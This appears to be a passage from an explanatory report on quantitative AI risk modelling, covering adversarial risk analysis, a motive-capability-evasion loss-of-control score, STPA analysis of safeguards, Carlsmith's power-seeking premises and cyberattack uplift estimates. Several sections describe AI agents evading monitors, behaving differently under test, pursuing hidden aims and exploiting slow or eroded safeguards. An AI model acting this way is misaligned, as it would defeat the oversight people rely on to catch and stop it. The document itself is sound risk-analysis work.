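Without research, the attacker always tries B, so the government should concentrate on B. With research, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns B would fail and tries A instead, so dividing the defences becomes the better choice, even though the two plans and their initial chances are the same in both columns. This matters for AI agents because some do this kind of research. In the ExploitGym test, agents sacrificed their own attempts so that others could learn from the results.

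Records of past attacks can also mislead when strong and weak attackers favour different methods. In another example, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, so a defender looking at these rates would strengthen the defences against A. But B worked better for both groups of attackers. Elite attackers, who had mostly used A, succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B. Ordinary attackers, who had mostly used B, succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Pushing either group from A to B would therefore roughly double its success rate. A company that compares incidents involving strong and weak AI models could make the same mistake if it had given the two kinds of model different work.

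### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis was a reply to this dispute that kept probabilities but calculated the opponent's choice instead of asking experts to guess it. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, introduced the method. It takes one side's point of view and looks for the defence *d* with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss of *d* = Σ π(a) × L(d, a), summed over the opponent's possible actions *a*

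Here L is the average loss if the defender chooses *d* and the opponent chooses *a*, and π is the probability that the opponent chooses *a*. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe π as the hardest quantity to obtain. To estimate it, the analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible goals, beliefs and resources. A computer then uses these probabilities to draw many versions of the opponent and works out what each would do. The share of versions that choose *a* is the estimate of π.

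If the computer draws 1,000 versions of the agent for the same four routes, 600 might know the success rates, 300 might wrongly believe that one of the strong routes is the weak one, and 100 might pick at random. All of the first group and a quarter of the last would then choose the weak route, giving it a probability of 62.5%. The overall chance of success would be 0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 5.75%, or about 12.9%. If the company repairs the weak route, the computer recalculates the choices.

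Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty, and this example has all of them. The first is chance, since even an attempt on the weak route succeeds only one time in five. The analyst also doesn't know what the agent believes, or whether it chooses by calculating or in some other way. Conventional game theory usually leaves out much of the last two kinds, because it assumes that opponents calculate perfectly and know a good deal about one another's beliefs. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), one of many works that apply the method to security problems, concerns people who attack their own organisation. An AI agent with access to a company's systems is in a somewhat similar position.

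The method still requires guesswork, because somebody has to choose the 600, 300 and 100, but the guess is now about what the opponent wants and knows rather than what the opponent will do. This helps if there is better evidence about motives and beliefs than about actions, as there may be for a terrorist group that has published its aims. The analyst may also need to model how the opponent models the analyst, and so on. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess, but nobody has shown that AI agents have the same limit.

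Analysts of AI systems have one advantage over counterterrorism officials, because the developer can run the same system thousands of times and watch what it does. However, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, a possibility that *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also raises.

### No baseline for loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and people find it very hard or impossible to regain control. Analysts estimating AI's effect on fraud or cyberattacks can start from the number of incidents that happened without AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, build their method around such a baseline in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), but note that loss of control doesn't have one.

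Suppose criminals commit 10,000 frauds a year without AI, and an analyst thinks a language model will raise that by 20%, to 12,000. If the true increase is 30%, the total is 13,000, and the analyst's total was only about 8% too low. The analyst can't estimate the risk of an AI system escaping human control as a percentage increase, because without AI that risk is zero. The analyst has to estimate the whole probability directly, so if that estimate is ten times too low, the total is also ten times too low.

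Some comparisons are still possible. Employees steal data and sabotage computers, so a company could compare an agent's record with that of the people who would otherwise have the same access. This would help it estimate the risk of theft and sabotage, but not the chance that nobody can stop the agent afterwards. A company could also compare a new model with its predecessor, which would show whether the risk had grown but not how large the predecessor's risk was.

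*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the usual quantitative method does not work here: there is no established way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has ever happened, and tests of how readily systems misbehave are too immature to supply the numbers. The Hugging Face break-in is a precedent only for a much smaller event. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes evidence about separate abilities from evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

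### Motive, means and opportunity

If nobody can count losses of control, an analyst can still ask what would have to be in place for one to happen. Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's 1979 theory of crime similarly holds that a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to prevent it. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two risk reports from 2026, by METR and by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, apply the idea of means, motive and opportunity to AI.

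Deliberate harm needs motive, means and opportunity at once, so a company that can't rule out a bad motive may still be able to show that its system lacks the ability to do serious damage or has no access to anything important. But the three can change together. A more capable model has more means, its owner is likely to trust it with more access, and it may also be better at finding opportunities that its owner overlooked.

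In November 2026, Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, turned the same idea into a number. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and evasion of monitoring (E), and multiplied the results:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

If a model scores 0.4, 0.6 and, for evasion, 0.5, the product is 0.12. Lowering the evasion score to 0.1 would cut the product to 0.024, while the average would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.37. Multiplying therefore fits the view that a system is dangerous only when it has all three properties.

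The three scores are averages over 13 aspects, which the researchers measured with 29 tasks. Motive has five aspects: curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, a preference for AI over people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The three capability aspects are the ability to work autonomously, skill at cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to biological and other weapons. The other five aspects concern evasion and include awareness of being monitored and willingness to deceive.

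Some of the tasks are debatable measures of risk. One of the two curiosity tests gives a model a higher score the more often it asks for clarification of an ambiguous request. The researchers treat this as a sign that the model seeks information, but many users would consider it careful, and it could prevent an agent from doing the wrong thing.

Huang and colleagues scored 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and five of Alibaba's Qwen models. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. The order depended on more than capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini did more to evade monitoring and failed more often in simulations. Three of the Qwen models could run with or without step-by-step reasoning, and their motive scores were 18 to 33% higher with it.

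To test whether the score predicts anything, the researchers built 400 simulated cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios fell into four groups: systems that alter themselves without permission, undermine rival agents, pursue hidden aims, or work together to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure if the model carried out the harmful act and a second AI model monitoring it didn't notice.

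The correlation between the models' overall scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no such trend. When the researchers compared every model on every scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The score was better at identifying which models fail often than at predicting where a given model would fail. With only 13 models, the 0.84 figure is uncertain, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The five Qwen models are also probably too alike to count as five separate pieces of evidence.

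The researchers also tried to reduce the risk in one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which failed in 32% of cases. Training aimed at its three worst motives cut this to 25%. Training on all five motives cut it by the same amount but did more damage to the model's general abilities. Warning the monitor about the model's particular strengths reduced the rate further, to 22%. These results are evidence that the separate scores can help developers decide what to work on.

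### Why a ranking is not a probability

The score isn't a probability, even of failure in the simulations. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, but no model scored above 0.17. A motive score of 0.4 is an average of results from several kinds of test, so it doesn't mean the model has a 40% chance of wanting to do harm.

A correlation does not measure the size of the risk. Suppose one model fails in 30% of simulations and another in 15%, and in real use the rates are 3 in 10 million and 1.5 in 10 million. If the real rates of all 13 models were a million times lower than their simulated rates, the correlation would still be 0.84. It would also be 0.84 if they were ten times lower. An insurer or a regulator would need to know how much lower the real rates are, which can't be worked out from the ranking.

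To estimate a real-world rate from the simulations, an analyst would need to know how often agents face such situations in real use. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, and the instructions in some of them push the agent towards it. In one, they suggest that safety constraints needlessly limit ability, so an agent that fails there may partly be following a bad instruction. The analyst would also need to know how often an unnoticed act leads to harm that people can't undo, which none of the simulations could test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the score against contained simulations, not real losses of control.

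The score and the simulations also draw on the same list of 13 aspects. Each scenario combines one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion, so the correlation is partly between two tests of similar things. A stricter check would fix the formula now, score models that developers have yet to release, and compare the results with incidents in ordinary use.

Averaging causes a further problem if the system can choose which of its abilities to use. Suppose a model scores 0.1 on four aspects of evasion and 0.6 on the fifth. Its average is 0.2, but a model that can identify its own strengths may rely on the fifth whenever it can, just as the agent with four routes takes the weak one. The overall score also leaves out opportunity in the detective's sense. It measures how well a model evades a monitor but not what its owner has given it access to, and the same model is much more dangerous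 with the password to a bank's payment system than without it.

### Hazards without a broken part

Carlucci and colleagues took a different approach, in a study from June 2026 that gives no probabilities at all. They applied methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to an imaginary AI company whose agents write its software. Their main method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a matter of control. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each control action, they then ask how it could be unsafe, for example because somebody takes it too late or doesn't take it at all. (They use "hazard" for a dangerous state of the whole system, which is broader than a dangerous ability.)

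One of their examples is a stop order that reaches an agent after it has done the damage. Suppose a monitor takes 30 minutes to report a dangerous change and the agent needs five minutes to make it. Even if the monitor detected every such change and the staff always responded correctly, they would be too late, and an analyst who looked only at failure rates would find no fault with the monitor.

Another method looks for gradual changes in everyday work. Reviewers may get used to false alarms, managers may grant exceptions, and the number of changes to check may grow faster than the staff. These shifts weaken several safeguards at once, for the same reasons. If two safeguards that were each out of order 1% of the time are now out 10% of the time, the chance that both are out in a given hour rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even if they still fail independently. With shared causes, it could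 be higher. This can happen without any agent planning it, but an agent looking for a weak moment would find one sooner.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that this second method assumes people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts to the safeguards. The control diagrams are more flexible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same general approach, and its list of causes includes a system that appears compliant while acting independently of its controls. But a company can't tell from a list of causes which one to deal with first. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank theirs because they had only public documents and thought estimates based on those documents would look better founded than they were.

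Carlucci and colleagues suggest things companies could measure, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the number of agent-written changes per human reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. A company can measure these without first determining what its agents are trying to do. Carlucci and colleagues would publish only summaries and give auditors the full figures in confidence, since the details could help an attacker, and presumably also an agent, find weaknesses in the safeguards.

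## Single equations for the probability of an AI catastrophe

In Communications of the ACM, Kartoun hoped that an equation for AI risk would stimulate scientific debate, as Frank Drake's had. Drake wrote his in 1961 while planning a meeting on the search for extraterrestrial life. Rohit Krishnan's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* quotes his account of it. Drake needed an agenda, so he listed everything one would have to know to predict how hard such life would be to detect. He then noticed that the items multiplied together gave the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

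N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets that develop life (f_l), the share of those on which intelligence appears (f_i), and the share of intelligent civilisations that people could detect (f_c). L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. If a new detectable civilisation appears every ten years and each stays detectable for 10,000 years, the galaxy contains about 1,000 of them at any time.

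The astronomer Jill Tarter called the equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". It gave astronomers a list of things to find out, and they have since found out some of them, such as that most stars have planets. But they still don't agree on the value of N. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) collected published estimates that ran from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the later factors, especially the chance that life begins, and better measurements of stars don't reduce it.

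Krishnan's essay proposes a version for AI with nine factors, including the probabilities that a system is truly intelligent, has its own goals, can deceive people, and is unique, meaning it has no rivals of its own kind. If each factor is 80%, the product is 13%, and if each is 50%, it is 0.2%. It is doubtful that a catastrophe requires all nine. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not unique, and they got as far as they did partly because hundreds of them cooperated.

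### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a more careful counterpart to Drake's equation. Joseph Carlsmith then worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and has since moved to Anthropic. The argument concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise of the argument a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

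| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate | Chance that all premises so far are true | Estimate plus ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 50% |
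| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to give a system exactly the right goals, but perhaps not so hard to make one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of ending human power, and that people would probably respond to damage on that scale.

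Adding ten points to every estimate, with a cap at 100%, raises the total from about 5% to about 13%. Subtracting ten points from every estimate lowers it to 1.6%. These two totals differ by a factor of eight, yet few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%. A ten-point change also has a larger proportional effect when the premise is less likely. Raising the third premise from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising the second from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

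Carlsmith reported that his low and high estimates for the premises gave total probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he revised the total to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new estimates for the premises. Reviewers of his report arrived at totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall probability of 9.9%.

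### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave him a 75% chance. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this figure required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Forecasters who have learned to distrust their confidence may hesitate to assign probabilities that high.

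One bad forecast doesn't prove much, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky's explanation of the error is sound. Each probability has to assume that the earlier stages have happened, and people struggle to imagine how much they would have learned by then.

Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI system and a disaster, and the industry is equally likely to be careless or careful. If it is careless, each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing, and if it is careful, 20%. Overall, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three chances together gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. The correct figure is 26%, because once the first safeguard has failed, the industry is probably careless, and the second then has a 68% chance of failing. If the second fails too, the third has a 76% chance of failing.

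Reluctance to give high probabilities causes a separate error. A person who never assigns a step more than 90% can't get an overall probability above 35% with ten steps, or 12% with twenty, however likely the event is. Someone who wants a low estimate can therefore get one by adding steps.

Multiplying the steps is valid, because the probability that several things all happen equals the product of their conditional probabilities. Some events also do need many things to go wrong. In a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim up can hide how many things it requires. He also tried versions with fewer steps, including one with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave a total of about 5%. This is weak evidence that the six-step figure was unbiased, because he already knew his earlier answer and tried to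 keep his numbers consistent with it.

A better check is to have people estimate the premises and the conclusion separately. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises, and their final median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the conclusion was 1%, five times as high, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Yudkowsky would expect a gap in this direction. Some of it may come from using medians, since the median answer to each premise can come from a different person.

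A chain of steps also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because somebody might build a dangerous system without any strong incentive, out of curiosity for example. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he leaves out AI that helps people do terrible things on purpose. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* roughly doubled the estimate by counting the other routes.

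An equation can include more than one route. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add two products together:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Both routes share the first two steps, and the second route applies only if the first route's third step doesn't happen. If every factor is 50%, the first route gives a probability of 12.5% and the second adds 6.25 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner consider only AI takeovers, so they say the total risk, including accidents and deliberate misuse, must be higher.

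*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) rejects a universal equation because different routes to catastrophe require different conditions. If an analyst multiplies capability by autonomy by access, a system with no autonomy gets a risk of zero, even though a person could use it to do enormous damage. The paper proposes tracing each route separately and requiring evidence for every step.

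Adding routes to disaster can also make an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Someone who lists ten independent routes and won't put any of them below 5% ends up with a total of at least 40%.

### What a single estimate hides

Sandberg and colleagues had a different objection to Drake's equation, which was that people usually enter a single number for each factor, as though they knew it exactly. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If an astronomer uses the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random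 from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make civilisations extremely rare. Our failure to detect other civilisations, which had seemed paradoxical, is then not very surprising.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, applied this method to Carlsmith's argument. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that somebody eventually builds AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, again lower than the direct estimate, which averaged 23.2% among the same people. The essay then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and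 around 5% were above 50%. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies all n results together and takes the nth root, so very small results have a lot of influence. The ordinary average of the simulations was still around 15%. To see how the two can differ so much, suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 100%. The four possible products are 100%, 1%, 1% and 0.01%. Their geometric mean is 1%, but their ordinary average is 25.5%, even though three of the four are 1% or less.

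The 25.5% is the right number for someone deciding how worried to be. If a worker has to open one of four crates whose chances of exploding are those four products, and doesn't know which crate is which, the chance of an explosion is 25.5%. An insurer who charged for a 1% risk would lose money on average. Drake's equation is different because it gives an expected number of civilisations, while astronomers wanted to know the chance that there are none. There can be a good chance of an empty galaxy even when the expected number is 100. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so its probability is the average over the possibilities. If the steps are independent, that average equals the product of the averages for each step (50.5% × 50.5% = 25.5%), so the spread around each average makes no difference.

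The essay therefore doesn't show that the survey's respondents should put the risk at 1.6%. It concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% is a fair betting price, and puts more weight on the finding that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That finding is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for research, as the worker with the crates might pay for an X-ray.

The author also admits that the method fails when the steps are correlated. In the two-step example, if both probabilities are always high or low together, their product is 100% half the time and 0.01% the other half, and the average rises from 25.5% to 50%. Picking each answer from a different respondent removes any such correlation, even though someone who expects one step to go badly may well expect the same of the next. The range of answers also reflects how much people disagree, which may be more or less than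 how uncertain each of them should be.

### Agreeing on a number without agreeing on its meaning

Parnas's objection to formulas without definitions applies to each factor separately. Suppose two people both give Carlsmith's third premise 40%, but one takes "much harder" to mean twice the cost and the other takes it to mean ten times. Their numbers match, but the second person is far more worried and would give a much higher number if "much harder" meant only twice the cost.

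One of the superforecasters gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness", one of the three properties of an APS system, could be defined in two ways. Carlsmith averaged the two forecasts. In the survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify that gap.

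The sixth premise, that permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a moral claim, so observing AI systems could not fully settle disagreement about it. Carlsmith gave it a probability of 95%, while the superforecasters' median was 40%. If the superforecasters had used his figure and kept their other estimates, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

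Carlsmith acknowledged that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, but replied that one person can still use them to work out a view by sticking to one interpretation throughout. He added that the overall outcome is less ambiguous than the steps. The first point is fair, but people who interpret the premises differently can't meaningfully compare their answers, and that comparison was much of the attraction of an equation. The second point holds only if people specify the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people include different things in "doom" and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Stricter wording helps, but as Carlsmith also noted, an overly precise premise can exclude scenarios that ought to count.

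### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, identifies four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI ("technical plateau"), or humanity might ban it ("cultural plateau"). If such systems are built, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity ("alignment"), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones ("oversight"). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The table gives the paper's examples of what different people might believe.

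| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues present these as illustrations rather than a forecast, but argue that the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable because every story faces serious difficulties. For instance, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 50% chance must be 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work to get the total probability of catastrophe down to 5%.

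Their totals are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. The long period makes oversight look especially weak. Oversight with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years.

The way the claims are arranged also affects the answer. Both methods multiply probabilities, and Carlsmith's premises can be read as survival stories, since his 65% for the first premise leaves a 35% chance that humanity is saved because nobody can build the systems. But someone who regards every claim about the far future as speculative and gives each one 20% will get very different answers from the two methods, without having learned anything new about AI. Carlsmith's six premises are all steps towards disaster, so the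 probability of catastrophe is 0.006%. The four survival stories are all ways out, so each has an 80% chance of failing, and the probability that all four fail is 41%.

The number of steps similarly affects the result. A person who answers 50% to every question gets 12.5% from Carlsmith's shorter version, 6.25% from the survival stories, 1.6% from the six premises and 0.2% from Krishnan's nine factors. If survival instead required four separate things to go right, the same answers would put the chance of disaster at 94%. Someone with consistent beliefs would get the same total from any complete equation for the same outcome and period. Anyone who uses one of these equations should therefore try at least one other and work out why the totals differ.

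Cappelen and colleagues think their list also helps people choose what to work on, but they raise a complication for their equation. Accidents may persuade governments to ban dangerous AI, so safety measures that prevent accidents could make a ban less likely. The alignment fan's total is 21.6%. Raising the chance that oversight succeeds from 40% to 50% would lower the total to 18%. But if better oversight also prevented the accidents that would have led to a ban, and the chance of a ban fell from 20% to zero, the total would be 22.5%, slightly worse than before.

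## What a full quantitative risk model has to specify

Carlsmith's six premises give the probability of one outcome by one date. A company deciding whether to release a model also has to know how often smaller harms would occur, how much damage each would do, and how many of them would happen without the model. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a method for estimating these quantities and applied it to cyberattacks.

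The method multiplies how often a harmful sequence of events starts by how likely it is to run to completion and how much damage it then does. For attacks by people, the frequency is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI could change either number, since cheap AI help may attract new attackers and faster work may let existing ones attack more often.

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

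### The six steps

The analysts began by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, they listed all 560 combinations of attacker, target and method types, then dropped the rare and unrealistic ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence companies.

Next they break each scenario into factors that a specialist can estimate. With too few factors, the specialist has to guess at a whole attack at once. With too many, the specialists may each picture a different way of carrying out the attack, and their combined estimates may describe one that nobody could carry out. If every step has to succeed, the chance of success is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's argument:

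P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

If there are several routes to the same result and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_m)

Each bracket is the chance that one route fails. An attacker might get into a network with a stolen password one time in three, or through a flaw in its software one time in four. If the two failures are independent, both routes fail half the time (2/3 × 3/4), so the attacker gets in half the time. If the software flaw exists only at companies where the stolen password also works, trying both routes doesn't help, and the chance stays at one in three. An attacker who can try only one route, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the company, also has at best a one in three chance, by using the password.

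The third step is to estimate the baseline from crime statistics, police reports and past cases, though loss of control has no such baseline. The fourth is to choose indicators of how much an AI system might help. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) because testers can run them cheaply on every new system. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI are more informative but expensive, and they go out of date when the next system appears.

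In the fifth step, specialists estimate how benchmark scores relate to the chance that a crime succeeds, because the scores don't measure this directly. They pick a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one an AI can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate how likely a gang with full access to that AI would be to complete a given step of the attack, such as the second. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from score to probability, which analysts can use for systems that don't exist yet. For each estimate, the specialists give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss the results as a group and then revise their estimates.

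Finally, a computer draws values from the specialists' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range of possible totals, much as Sandberg and colleagues did for Drake's equation.

The model arranges the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Each box stands for something uncertain, such as whether the attacker gets in. An arrow from one box to another means that the answer in the first changes the probabilities in the second. If an analyst enters a higher benchmark score, the computer updates the probabilities of the steps that the score points to, and then the estimate of the damage. Arrows can also represent shared causes. A box for the attacker's skill could point to several steps, to reflect that an attacker who is good at one tends to be good at the others.

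### An invented example

Suppose an attack has three steps, all of which have to succeed.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of step 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of step 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 9% |
| Expected successes per year | 10 | 40.5 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
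| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $40.5 million |

No estimated factor rises by more than half, but together the increases roughly quadruple the expected damage. There are 2.25 times as many attempts, and each is 1.8 times as likely to succeed. A study that measured only how much AI raises an attack's chance of success would have missed the larger increase, which is in the number of attempts.

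### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing weapons designs. They also include sabotage of power companies and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

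The most fully described scenario is ransomware against businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The baseline has 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps. The best guesses for the chance of passing each step are between 50% and 90%, and multiplying them gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, mostly for recovery rather than ransom. The baseline expected loss is therefore about $102 million a year.

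Criminals don't publish their records, so the researchers had to estimate these figures. They started their count of gangs with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, that 40% of the gangs attacked businesses of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked the data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That left roughly 10 gangs. They calculated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 a year from the time an attack takes, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a gang might need to stay motivated. They chose 200, and choosing 400 instead would have doubled the baseline.

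The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the uplift, and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 estimates for this one scenario, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts, each described as having a different career in security. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

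In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right because all five were the same language model. Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty, and another gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

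The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware attacks on these businesses. The researchers calculated a 90% probability that the average yearly loss lies between the low and high figures.

| AI available to the attackers | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

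For the systems of late 2025, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The $103 million isn't comparable to the baseline of $102 million, because the researchers got the baseline by multiplying best guesses and the $103 million from a simulation. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. To measure uplift, the researchers compared the average of the simulated results with AI to the average without it.

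By that measure, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the one about email fraud by amateurs. The researchers had selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the same proportion may not hold across all types of cyberattack.

The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where the expected damage fell. The simulated experts often reasoned that current AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found another cause. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. The method calculates the average of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. If the baseline damage has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $4.5 million, the average is $1.5 million. If a simulated expert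 raises the best guess to $1.1 million but gives a range from $0.8 million to $1.4 million, the average falls to $1.1 million. The same effect may have reduced the uplift in some of the other seven scenarios.

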